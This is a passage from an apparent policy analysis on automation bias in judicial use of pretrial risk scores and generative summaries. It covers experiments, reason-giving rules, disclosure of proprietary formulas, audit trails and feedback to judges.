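Another approach is to make judges consider the opposite case. Zenker and colleagues (2018) asked Swedish professional and lay judges to list reasons for and against before they assessed a piece of evidence in a mock case. The exercise slightly reduced bias among the professional judges but had no detectable effect among the lay judges. Neither group had shown much bias to begin with, so there was little room to improve. In a bail court, the equivalent would be to have judges write down the best reason to think the score is wrong.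 This would at least send them back to the record, but no experiment has shown that it would help them find errors.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Most software shows the tool's answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk of reoffending for prisoners in Catalonia. Officials see its assessment, then press a button to confirm or modify it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. For the reasons given earlier, that agreement rate alone can't prove deference. But the software has no step for officials to record what they would have concluded without the assessment, and seeing its number first may anchor their own estimate to it.

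One remedy is to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the risk score. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen had online participants read short profiles of 40 defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some participants never saw a risk score, some saw it from the start, and some got an answer form already filled in with it. Others made their own estimate, saw the score and could then revise. According to Agudo and colleagues, the participants who estimated first were the most accurate.

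Agudo and colleagues tested the order of advice and judgment more directly in two experiments. In the first, 150 adults in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and incorrectly in the third. Half the participants saw its rating before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterward. Across both experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

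In this design the mistake was fairly easy to spot, because all the witness statements in a case pointed toward the same verdict. A bail file is more ambiguous. The participants were also laypeople, which the researchers justify by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike.

The most informative numbers come from a study of food choices, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI system gave the right advice 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the advice with an explanation, with or without the system's confidence level. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These last three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick acceptance of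 the advice. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced automation bias, but they still followed nearly half of the AI's wrong advice, and people who had no AI did much better on those questions. Forcing made almost no difference to the overall score, apparently because people also rejected some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 percent with explanations to about 67 percent with forcing.

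The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment did not show that deciding first works better than a delay. Showing the AI's confidence also made no significant difference. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones, and those with more trust in the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong. A court that chose software by asking judges which version they liked could easily end up with the one that produces the most automation bias.

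A tool could also offer advice only when a person seems to need it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants first predicted what a defendant would do. A program then showed them the risk score only if it was likely to be more accurate than their prediction. People predicted better with this selective advice than with advice in every case. Selective advice would be awkward in court, because a defense lawyer could reasonably ask why the judge saw a score for her client and not for the next defendant. A judge might also take the absence of a score as confirmation that she was right.

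Deciding before seeing the tool's prediction has a drawback, because the judge may become attached to her first answer. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who used the PSA and suggest in *The Intuitive-Override Model* that a risk tool can help judges question their hunches. That benefit is lost if a judge commits to her hunch and then defends it. In an experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction, and changed their answers in only a minority of cases. The same reluctance would have harmed the decisions of the many mid-Atlantic judges who did worse than their tool.

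Deciding before seeing the scores therefore works best with a tool whose mistakes a judge can recognize. A court could show her the nine facts behind the PSA, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the scores. She would read "pending charge: yes" as a claim about the defendant that might be false, before seeing the 5 it helped produce. The court would also have a record of what she intended to do without the score, which nobody could check in the Loomis case. The provisional decision is part of her deliberations, so the court would need to seal it. A hurried judge could also defeat the purpose by entering the same provisional answer every time.

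### Explanations, warnings and training

Judges may have no use for the kind of explanation that software offers, even though explanations should help them find mistakes. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes sessions in which eight sitting state judges thought aloud while deciding cases with the PSA. The tool came with counterfactual explanations, which show how a score would change if a fact about the defendant were different. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the explanations and did not change their decisions, because their job was to decide about the defendant in front of them.

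The judges' objection is sensible if the recorded facts are correct, but the same information is more useful when a fact may be wrong. For the 22-year-old shoplifter, the pending charge raised the new-arrest score from 3 to 5, so it was the entry most worth checking. A report with the note "this score depends heavily on the pending charge, which staff matched by name only" would give the judge a specific fact to check. The sessions did not test this kind of explanation.

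General warnings seem to do very little. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the flight task and compared several safeguards. Students who were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of the six false instructions. Those told they must check followed 3.31, and those taught about the two kinds of error people make with such aids, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better than the first. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did having a second crew member share the monitoring.

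The effect of the briefing on known errors mildly supports the European rule that people who oversee a high-risk tool should be aware of automation bias. But the students who received the briefing still followed more than 40 percent of the false instructions, and it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. They also had accurate gauges always in view. Judges have no such gauges, so training would have to teach them how to check doubtful entries as well as warn them that such entries exist.

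The result for two-person crews is also a caution for courts that rely on a second reviewer. If a pretrial officer, a prosecutor and a judge all receive the same report, each may assume that another has checked it. Naming one person to verify a particular entry would probably work better than making all three responsible for the whole report.

### When only departures need reasons

A rule like New Jersey's, which requires judges to give reasons only when they depart from the tool's recommendation, could increase the deference it is meant to prevent, because agreeing takes less work. If an explanation takes three minutes to type and the hearing lasts five, a judge with a slight doubt about a recommendation has a good reason to ignore the doubt.

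The content of the reasons might also discourage judges from overriding the tool. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025) notes that scholars expect written reasons to make judges adhere more strictly to legal norms. This is usually good, but a judge may come to treat the county's release matrix as one of those norms and avoid departing from it.

Some field evidence comes from the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, where workers were less successful at correcting scores that were mistakenly high. Departing from the highest scores required a supervisor's approval, which may have discouraged workers from acting on their doubts, though the alarming "mandatory" label could have done so by itself.

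Kentucky judges with a similar duty kept rejecting recommendations, giving reasons such as "flight risk". This suggests that the asymmetry does little to discourage overrides when a two-word reason is enough. If a court starts sending such entries back, it will get better explanations, but disagreeing will also take judges more work.

A rule that discourages overrides can improve decisions overall while making automation bias worse. Take the earlier example of Judge A, who overrode 300 recommendations out of 1,000, and Judge B, who overrode 60. Suppose a duty to explain departures leads each judge to drop half of her overrides at random. Judge A's wrong decisions fall from 320 to 210, while Judge B's rise from 80 to 90. Yet both judges now catch only 20 of the tool's 100 errors instead of 40, so both show more automation bias.

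Requiring written reasons would mainly discourage overrides based on vague impressions, which are harder to explain on a form. A judge who has a clear fact, such as a threatening text message, can explain herself quickly and will probably still depart from the recommendation. If impressions are mostly noise, as they seem to have been for the weaker mid-Atlantic judges, the requirement would remove more bad overrides than good ones. But it would not make a judge check a recommendation she is content to follow.

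The alternatives are to require reasons for every decision or only for detention. The table shows when a judge would have to write reasons under each rule.

| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Reasons for departures | Reasons for every decision | Reasons for detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, and she releases | No | Yes | No |
| Release, but she detains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detain, but she releases | Yes | Yes | No |
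| Detain, and she detains | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quickest choice | Follow the tool | Depends on the form | Release |

Requiring judges to give reasons for every decision removes the incentive to agree with the tool only if explaining agreement takes as much work as explaining an override. If a judge can agree by writing "I adopt the recommendation" but needs a paragraph of facts to override, following the tool is still quicker. To even out the work, the judge would have to state which input she checked in either case. At three minutes each, 40 explanations would take two hours of a judge's day, and most judges would soon have a stock paragraph ready to paste.

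Requiring written reasons only for detention makes judges explain the decisions in which a mistake would deprive someone of liberty, whatever the tool recommends. A judge who accepts a wrong recommendation to detain has to defend the result, so she has some reason to examine the facts behind it. But if a low score leads her to overlook a threat against a former partner, she can release the defendant without writing anything. A court could reduce that risk by also requiring a short note on recent threats in domestic violence cases, which would take far less work than a full explanation in every case.

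The detention rule seems the better choice for most bail courts. It gives the judge no reason to prefer the tool's answer to her own, and unlike a departure rule, it applies when she accepts a harsh recommendation. It makes release the easier choice, so courts using it should watch for careless releases. No experiment has compared the three rules.

### Can oversight make a bad tool look safe?

In the best-known critique of these safeguards, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that they can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. European data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada's federal government requires a human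 to make the final decision when agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when public bodies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions.

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it. He concludes from the research that they can't reliably do so. An unintended political effect of these policies is that officials adopt a flawed or controversial tool they might otherwise have rejected, because a human will have the last word. If the tool goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who had the power to override it.

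A county might buy a tool for bail decisions that nobody has tested on local defendants, and answer critics by saying that the tool only advises and judges remain free to disagree. If a judge later follows a wrong score and jails someone needlessly, the county can say that she should have caught the error, even though it gave her five minutes and no means of checking. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that this kind of oversight may become "procedural theater".

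Green proposes requiring what he calls institutional oversight before an agency adopts a tool, rather than banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. It would publish this justification, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved it. It could not adopt a tool that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, whatever role a human had. Green points out that governments often promote risk tools as "evidence-based" while offering no evidence for the oversight that is supposed to make them safe.

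Judges often reject these tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the tools' effects on decisions modest at most. This is a good reply to predictions of blind obedience in bail courts, but a weaker one to Green's proposal, because a judge who ignores a tool is not overseeing it. A judge who overrides good and bad recommendations alike provides no protection against the bad ones. A county would also struggle to show that a tool improves decisions if it hardly affects them.

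The phrase "can't reliably oversee" also arguably sets a high bar. The hotline workers caught many wrong scores, and in the food experiment, forcing people to think raised their accuracy on bad advice from 8 to 27 percent. If the tool will stay in use anyway, catching some errors is better than catching none. But Green's main concern is whether it should be in use, and a safeguard that catches a quarter of the errors does little to justify buying a bad tool, even if it supports keeping a good one.

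Human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. A defendant can argue with a judge, tell her about a sick child and appeal her reasons. Green acknowledges the value of discretion that responds to a person's circumstances. Someone who defends oversight on this ground does not need to show that it reduces automation bias. But they should not present it as protection against a faulty score, since a defendant may get a courteous hearing and still go to jail because of a clerk's mistake.

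The most difficult objection for Green is that a county cannot prove its judges oversee a tool well in real cases before any judge has used it. Requiring that proof before adoption could also leave defendants with unaided judges for years. Those judges never had to pass such a test, and most of those in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool.

A staged approval would meet most of this objection. Judges could first decide a set of old cases in which researchers knew some scores were wrong. If the judges caught enough of the errors, the public body could approve a limited trial, and it could approve wider use only if the trial went well. The Dane County and Utah trials show that some courts will agree to randomized tests. Green's proposal is reasonable in this form, and it would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool instead of on the defendant.

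### What no court has tested

No published experiment has measured whether requiring judges to document their overrides makes them better at catching a tool's errors in real cases. The trials in Dane County and Utah randomly varied whether judges saw the PSA, not whether they had to explain their decisions. Kentucky began requiring reasons as part of a wider bail reform, so any later change in decisions could have had several causes.

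The federal probation data come closest to testing whether written reasons help. Officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing, yet their overrides made the tool less accurate. There was no comparison group of officers who were exempt from this requirement, so it is unclear whether overrides would have been worse without it.

A county could test whether written reasons reduce automation bias by requiring judges, in randomly chosen weeks, to write reasons for every detention or supervision order before signing it. In the other weeks, judges would follow existing practice. Randomizing by week would be better than randomizing by case, because a judge who checks one file carefully may carry the habit into the next.

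Shortly after each hearing, a separate team would recheck the criminal record the tool had used, using fingerprints where possible. The team would report any error at once so the court could correct the order. Researchers would count how many of those errors the judge had already noticed. This would measure automation bias directly, without planting false information in anyone's case.

The trial would have to be large. If 2 percent of reports contained an important error, testing each rule on 5,000 cases would yield about 100 errors per rule. A trial of that size would probably detect a rise from 20 to 35 percent in the share of errors that judges caught, but it would not detect a rise from 20 to 25 percent. The Utah trial was about this large, so a few counties working together could run one. It should last at least a year, because a judge may write careful reasons in the first month and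 be pasting the same sentence by the sixth.

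## Who checks the record, and what can they do about what they find?

A court can look for errors in its risk reports without running an experiment, because several people already have a reason to check. The defendant knows whether a charge in the report is his. An appeal court can send a case back, an administrator can switch a tool off, and researchers can see patterns that don't show up in a single hearing. Each needs a different part of the audit trail, and some have had to go to court to get it.

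### The defendant and counsel

John Walls pleaded no contest in Kansas to making a criminal threat, and the state's guidelines called for probation. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire, rated him high risk. That allowed the judge to place him under community corrections, a program limited to people the tool rates at moderate risk or above. His lawyer argued that the rating did not fit a man with no drug or alcohol problem and only nonviolent misdemeanors on his record. He also asked to see the questions, answers and points, but the defense got only the cover page, which showed totals under general headings.

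In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence and ordered a new sentencing, with the completed assessment available to his lawyer. State law entitled counsel to the whole presentence report, which included the assessment. Withholding the assessment also violated due process, because the trial judge had to rely on the score to choose Walls's program, and Walls could not challenge the facts behind that score.

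Seeing the answers does not guarantee a better result. In *State v. Stone*, a 2021 Kansas case, a woman contested her LSI-R score and her placement in the same program, but the appeals court affirmed her sentence.

The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) lists what a detained person and their lawyer need to know: which data about the person the system used, where the data came from, and the logic that led from the data to the recommendation. A bail lawyer needs this information before the hearing, along with someone who can correct an entry immediately. In the shoplifter's case, the fingerprint check came eight days after the hearing, and he spent those days under closer supervision than his own record called for.

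A court could shorten the delay by extending a rule that the PSA's manual already applies to unclear out-of-state charges. If the defense gives a specific reason to doubt an entry and staff can't confirm the entry by the hearing, they would recalculate the score without it. Requiring a specific reason, such as a match by name only, would stop lawyers from routinely disputing every entry.

### When the formula is a trade secret

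A lawyer can correct a wrong input without seeing the formula, but she needs the formula, or an expert who has seen it, to argue that the tool gives her client's age too much weight. Loomis never received the COMPAS weights, and the Kansas court excluded proprietary material from its order because Walls had not asked for any.

A later case shows that a court can compel the company to hand over its formula. People serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles sued New York's parole board, which must consider COMPAS scores. They argued that the tool sometimes counts youth against a prisoner. One plaintiff, convicted at 13, had a high score for felony violence at 26. In February 2021 the judge ordered Northpointe to produce its norm-group data and the statistical models behind two recidivism scales. Only eight named lawyers and any experts whom the company or the court approved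 could see them.

In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the plaintiffs chose Cynthia Rudin, whose team had tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from Florida data, to review Northpointe's confidential material. Northpointe objected that giving her access would threaten its existence, and pointed out that she had called for putting the company out of business. The judge found her remarks troubling but let her see the material. She had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. The judge saw no sign that a critic was more likely than anyone else to break such an order.

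Courts have gone further with software that produces trial evidence. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court ordered access, under a protective order, to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked a murder defendant to a revolver and a ski mask through tiny traces of DNA. The court wrote that "hiding the source code is not the answer." A defendant must first show a particular need for access. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including what the defense expert says), how specific it is, how to protect the company's intellectual property, and anything else unique to the case.

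The court's best argument was that earlier reviews had found faults in other software. Outsiders had found significant errors in the code of a breathalyzer used in New Jersey. In 2017 a review showed that a New York City DNA program, which prosecutors had relied on in thousands of cases, did not work as intended. Analysts had also found coding errors in a competitor of TrueAllele. The Dutch probation tool had the same kind of fault, and nobody noticed it for seven years.

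*Pickett* does not settle the matter for risk scores. It concerns a hearing on whether new scientific evidence is reliable enough for trial, and judges don't normally hold such a hearing before looking at a bail report. Few bail defendants could afford an expert to support the request anyway.

Protective orders may be too strict to allow a real review. According to CaseBriefsCo's summary of *State v. Pickett*, the restrictions at issue would have stopped the defense expert from compiling or running the code and from emailing other experts about it. He also doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability for a leak. Secrecy can also spread out of habit. Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project* reports that parties in civil cases often don't contest protective orders, and that the use of these orders has grown beyond legitimate purposes.

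The most serious drawback of a protective order is that it can hide an error from other people the error affects. If Rudin found that COMPAS mishandled age, she could tell the lawyers in the New York case but not a defendant in Wisconsin. A judge could fix this by adding an exception that lets an expert report an error to the court and lets the court notify other users of the tool.

Idaho was the first state to pass a law requiring transparency in pretrial risk assessment tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). Under the law, published in FindLaw's *Idaho Statutes § 19-1910*, the public can inspect and test the data and documents used to build and validate a tool. A party to a criminal case can review every calculation behind the defendant's own score, and nobody can use a trade-secret claim to block discovery of the tool's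 documents. The law applies to any process that scores factors to recommend bail or conditions, even a simple grid, so it applies whether or not a checklist counts as AI. It does not cover sentencing tools.

An early version of the law, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019), would also have required the state to validate a tool as "free of bias" before using it. The final law omits that clause, which would have been hard to satisfy because the several statistical definitions of fairness can conflict.

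For bail, a ban on secrecy is better than a protective order because a bail hearing is over in minutes, while the New York parole case had been going for more than three years when the judge admitted Rudin. A ban could drive away suppliers who refuse to publish their formulas, but a court would probably lose little accuracy, since the public PSA and the secret COMPAS predict about equally well. A protective order makes more sense for people already sentenced on a secret score, who need someone to examine the tool used on them.

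### What an appeal court can do

Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they rarely overturn how a trial judge weighed the facts. Walls won because denying him the assessment was a legal error. If he had seen every answer and argued only that the judge gave the score too much weight, he would have had to show abuse of discretion, which is much harder. He might not have been able to appeal at all, because Kansas does not allow appeals against a sentence within the guidelines. The court heard his case because he was challenging the procedure.

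An audit trail helps most when it lets someone challenge a factual error instead of the weight the judge gave the score. It is nearly impossible to prove that a judge trusted a score too much, but an appeal court can check in a few minutes whether the judge relied on a report that counted another man's charge.

If the reasons are missing, the court can send the case back for them, as New Jersey's courts did in Baker and C.W., but that is slow. Appeals also give a skewed picture of a tool's mistakes, because a defendant who goes free on too low a score has no reason to appeal. Appeal judges see one case at a time, so they could correct the shoplifter's supervision without learning that the same stranger's charge had raised other people's scores.

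### What a court administration can do

An administrator can correct the data, recalibrate the tool or suspend it, depending on the fault. Suppose a county's report gives a 20 percent chance of missing court for a certain score, but two years of records show that 12 percent of people with that score did. If people with higher scores still miss court more often, the county can correct the percentages and reconsider its release matrix. The new figure would describe only people whom judges released (the selective labels problem). If the software is treating dismissed charges as pending, recalibration won't help. The court should stop using the scores until someone fixes the fault, then review the orders already made.

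The most detailed American guidance comes from the Council on Criminal Justice, whose AI task force is led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. The council's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) defines meaningful human oversight as review with access to information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. A fifteen-second bail hearing doesn't meet that definition, however good the form is. The framework also treats a system as prohibited if it impairs someone's right to contest a decision and the agency can't fix the problem. A secret risk score might well impair that right.

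In its advice on courts, the Council on Criminal Justice compares a tool with what judges do now. It says risk may rise if the tool makes reasoning less transparent, gives one side an information advantage or is harder for the defense to contest, but may stay level or fall if the tool makes hidden biases measurable. The Council asks agencies to publish regular reports on how often staff override a tool and why.

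The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) calls for a full reassessment of such tools every year, and an immediate one after systematic errors, signs of bias, a major update or use on a new population. For tools already in use, the Council's *Appendix I* (2026) recommends that agencies start with those that influence detention, sentencing or release, and those that have drawn complaints or legal challenges.

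The framework is voluntary, and two of its details are weak. It says vendors should carry out the reassessment after an error, which leaves them investigating their own products, although elsewhere it requires independent validation of high-risk tools. It also lists the ability to freeze a tool only among the extra safeguards for complex systems, but the Dutch probation services had to pause their formula even though it was simple.

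In September the task force published the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), three worked examples covering police report-writing software, public defenders' use of general AI tools, and the classification of prisoners. None covers a tool that advises judges on bail or sentencing, so courts have to decide for themselves what "enough time" means on a busy morning.

### How a steady 90 percent can hide a fault

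Administrators who watch only the concurrence rate, which is appealing because software can calculate it automatically, could miss errors in the tool's reports. In an invented example, a county court hears 1,000 bail cases a quarter, and its judges follow the tool's recommendation in 900. Then a software update causes the tool to count some dismissed charges as pending. In the next quarter, the fault changes the recommendation in 50 reports from release without supervision to release with weekly check-ins, even though the court record attached to each report shows the dismissal.

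| Reports after the update | Number | Judge followed the recommendation | Concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fault | 950 | 851 | 90% |
| With a dismissed charge counted as pending | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The overall concurrence rate has not changed, but the judges accepted 49 of the 50 faulty recommendations. If they had rejected all 50, the rate would have fallen to 85 percent. An administrator who saw a falling rate as a sign of trouble would then have worried about judges who were correctly rejecting faulty recommendations.

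Other entries in the audit trail would expose the fault. Starting on the day the version number changes, the share of reports with a pending charge rises from 20 to 25 percent, although the police are arresting the same kinds of people as before. Comparing the pending charges in the reports with the clerk's records each night would find every mismatch.

The court could also have learned of the problem from the one judge who disagreed. She wrote in her override reasons, "The report counts the March case as pending, but the court dismissed it in May." If someone at the court had been reading those reasons each week, that sentence would have led them to the other 49 defendants.

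Reviewers can also use the log to roughly estimate the harm. Suppose that before the update, when the tool recommended unsupervised release for defendants with similar records, judges still ordered check-ins for 8 percent of them. At that rate, about 4 of the 50 would have had check-ins anyway, so the fault put roughly 45 people under supervision they would otherwise have avoided.

### Signs of automation bias

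A court that doesn't yet know where its errors are can look for indirect signs. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to review case files rather than a finding against a judge.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrence by risk level | Judges follow nearly every recommendation at one level | Cases at that level are easy |
| Decisions on either side of a cut-off | Orders change sharply with one more point | Judges agree with the county's policy |
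| Time from report to order | Errors survive mostly in the fastest decisions | Staff make more errors on busy days |
| Wording of reasons | The same sentence appears in hundreds of cases | Many cases raise the same issue |
| Direction of overrides, by group | Harsher overrides fall mainly on one group | The charges or evidence differ |

Comparing defendants just above and below a cut-off requires their raw point totals. Defendants with 6 and 7 points on the PSA's new-arrest scale are nearly alike but get different scores. If judges order close supervision for 30 percent of those with 6 points and 80 percent of those with 7, the recommendation is probably changing their decisions, though this would not show that the decisions are wrong.

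The court can measure decision times by comparing when the report arrived with when the judge signed the order. It can check for repeated wording with software that strips out names and dates and counts identical sentences. A stock sentence about the law is harmless, but it is a problem if "I have reviewed the criminal history" appears in 400 cases, including the 49 with an obvious mistake.

Group comparisons should also cover factors the tool already counts, such as housing. Goh and colleagues found that New York City judges were only about half as likely to follow a release recommendation for people with no current address as for people with stable housing. An average across all defendants would not have shown this difference.

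A court can measure the bias more directly by testing judges on old cases with known errors, much like the test proposed earlier for approving a tool. It could give each judge 40 files, with names changed and a mistake planted in 10 of them, and count how many mistakes the judge catches. If 20 judges caught 100 of the 200 mistakes, the court could estimate its overall catch rate at between about 43 and 57 percent. A single judge who caught 5 of 10 might have a true rate anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. The test can therefore show whether the court as a whole has a problem, but 10 mistakes per judge are too few to identify the worst judge.

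Judges will probably be more careful in a test than in their daily work, so the result will likely overstate how well they catch mistakes. A court should never plant mistakes in real cases to avoid this problem, because a planted mistake could send someone to jail.

### Outside researchers and the public

Outsiders can find some faults in a tool without its formula. The Center for Justice Innovation describes ProPublica's analysis of a widely used tool in Broward County, Florida. Using the tool's scores and data on later arrests, ProPublica found that the tool consistently labeled Black defendants as higher risk even when they were not arrested again. Such an analysis can show that errors fall unequally on different groups, but finding out why requires the tool's inputs and weights.

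Better logs would also help show whether judges looked at the assessment, which Goh and colleagues had to leave open for New York. If each order included a report number, researchers could at least separate decisions made with a report from those made without one.

The public mostly needs to know which tools exist, how well they work and how often judges depart from them. Even learning which tools exist can be hard. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of tools in British criminal justice, found that information was difficult to obtain and often too limited to evaluate the tools properly. Future of Good's *Little disclosure of AI in Canadian policing and criminal justice systems* reports that Canadian jurisdictions have no duty to disclose the AI tools they use. The Law Commission of Ontario proposes giving extra oversight duties to existing bodies,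 such as the province's Inspector General of Policing, until a dedicated supervisor exists.

A legislature can require regular reports, as California's penal code does. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) is one such report. Public officials can also decline to adopt a tool. According to the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission, requiring risk assessment across Ohio lacked support because of concerns about bias, although local judges may still choose to use it.

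Published records should not expose defendants. In Kansas, presentence reports are mostly open to the public, but the rules published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes allow only the parties, the judge and certain agencies to see the risk assessment. A court can follow the same principle by publishing totals and leaving out any group so small that a neighbor could recognize someone in it.

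### Should anyone track individual judges?

The log that exposes a faulty input can also show how often each judge departs from the tool. Some Chinese courts have used this kind of comparison to supervise judges. Their software compares a judge's proposed decision with earlier judgments in similar cases and raises an alert if it deviates too far. The alert may also go to the judge's superiors. In a 2022 opinion on AI, China's Supreme People's Court supported deviation warnings but insisted that AI must not replace the judge's decision.

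There is a reasonable case for such alerts. Two people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences because they had different judges, and an alert might reveal a bribe or a sentence outside the legal range. But an alert measures distance from past practice, which may be wrong. Among the 50 faulty reports in the invented county, an alert for departing from the tool would have flagged only the judge who noticed the dismissed charge. If her superiors controlled her promotion, she might not have pointed out the next error.

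A French law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. The penalties include up to five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could put pressure on judges and encourage litigants to shop for a favorable court.

The ban protects judges from being ranked, but it also makes their bad habits harder to find. Someone who suspected that one French judge treated foreign defendants more harshly than her colleagues did could not use published judgments to compare them by name. Judges exercise public power, and the Harris County magistrates often disagreed with one another on similar cases, so defendants have good reason to want someone to examine such differences.

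Publishing each judge's concurrence rate would be a poor way to do it, though. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who outperformed the tool overrode it about as often as the others, so voters could not have used the rate to tell which judges were doing well. Publishing it would also have given elected judges another reason to follow a recommendation to detain.

Confidential feedback avoids much of this pressure. Each judge would privately receive her own figures, and the public would see only the court's totals. Goh and colleagues recommend something similar for New York, where judges would get training, regular follow-up information and "encouragement" about the science behind the tool. They accept that complete agreement with the tool is neither realistic nor necessary. But they would have the city agencies that created and fund the tool inform judges about its value, and a judge might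 take encouragement from those agencies as pressure to agree.

The content of feedback to judges matters more than who can see it. Telling a judge that she overrides more often than 80 percent of her colleagues encourages her to conform, even if nobody else sees the figure. She would learn more from seeing the faulty entries she accepted last quarter, or how many of the defendants she released against a recommendation came back to court. Both would help her see her mistakes without implying how often she should agree with the tool.

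A judge can also ignore private feedback, and court totals can hide one judge's unfair treatment of a group of defendants. A panel of senior judges from outside the county could hold each judge's figures and open a judge's files only if a large difference persisted after accounting for the charges and records in her cases. The panel would pass evidence of misconduct to the body that already disciplines judges, and could not use how often a judge agrees with the tool in decisions about pay or promotion. In a county with only two judges, each could work out the other's figures from the totals, so the state should publish that county's figures only when combined with its neighbors'.

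## What changes when the tool writes text instead of giving a score?

Generative tools can summarize a case file, list events by date or draft a court order. Any of these could change whether someone goes to jail, even though the judge may have nothing to override. A court can count how often its judges follow a recommendation, but it can't do this for a case summary, because a summary doesn't advise the judge to do anything.

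Many courts already use tools that write text. In an October 2025 survey of member states by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, 46 percent of the 33 respondents reported generative AI use in their courts, mostly for summarizing documents and other editorial work (*Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*, 2025). Judges in England and Wales have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, according to a justice minister's written answer (Sackman, *Courts*, 2025).

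### How a summary can change a decision

The 31-year-old man in an earlier example smashed his former partner's windshield. The risk scores pointed to release without supervision, but the judge ordered GPS monitoring because of a text message. Suppose she has five minutes and reads a summary instead of the file. It might be this one:

> The defendant is 31, works full time and has no criminal record. He is charged with breaking the windshield of a former partner's car. A no-contact order is in force. Police report one later text message.

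Or it might be this one:

> The defendant is charged with breaking his former partner's windshield. On Monday a deputy served him with an order not to contact her. On Tuesday he texted her, "I know when you leave for work." He is 31, works full time and has no criminal record.

Both summaries are accurate, and neither contains a recommendation. But a judge who read only the first would probably release him without supervision. An auditor would see that the judge had followed the tool's recommendation and would find no false statement in the summary.

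A chronology can mislead in the same way. If it lists a missed court date on June 3 but omits the defendant's admission to hospital on June 2, an absence caused by illness looks like defiance.

A draft order influences the decision more directly because it must contain an outcome. If the judge has decided on release and asks the software to write that up, she has still made the decision. But if a clerk asks only for "a draft order", the software picks the outcome, and the draft is in effect a recommendation. The judge can accept it by signing, but has to write new reasons to reverse it.

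Tools that write text could soon matter in California's criminal courts. *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, by Mihalovich and Johnson, describes a Los Angeles pilot, begun in February 2026, of a tool from the company Learned Hand. Six judges and their research attorneys use it, mainly in civil cases, to summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. The contract also covers motions to suppress evidence and motions by convicted people seeking relief. The court says it is testing the tool on motions it has already decided, though the contract permits use in live cases. One judge heard colleagues suggest that the tool could someday draft tentative decisions on claims of racial bias, and feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court says it has not begun using the tool for such claims.

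### Why an omission is hard to catch

The PSA report has nine factors, so a missing one leaves a visible gap. An ordinary summary has no fixed list of contents, so an omission is harder to notice. A judge who checks every sentence against the file will catch invented facts but not a threatening text message that the summary left out. To find that, she would have to read the file itself, which takes the time the summary was meant to save. Spot checks don't help much. If the message is on one page of a 60-page file and she reads six pages at random, she has a 10 percent chance of seeing it.

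CEPEJ's guidelines define a hallucination as output that contradicts the source or adds false information. That definition doesn't cover a true summary that omits the most important fact. However, the guidelines do tell judges to check that a summary faithfully matches the original, and they warn of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by the software stops consulting the original documents.

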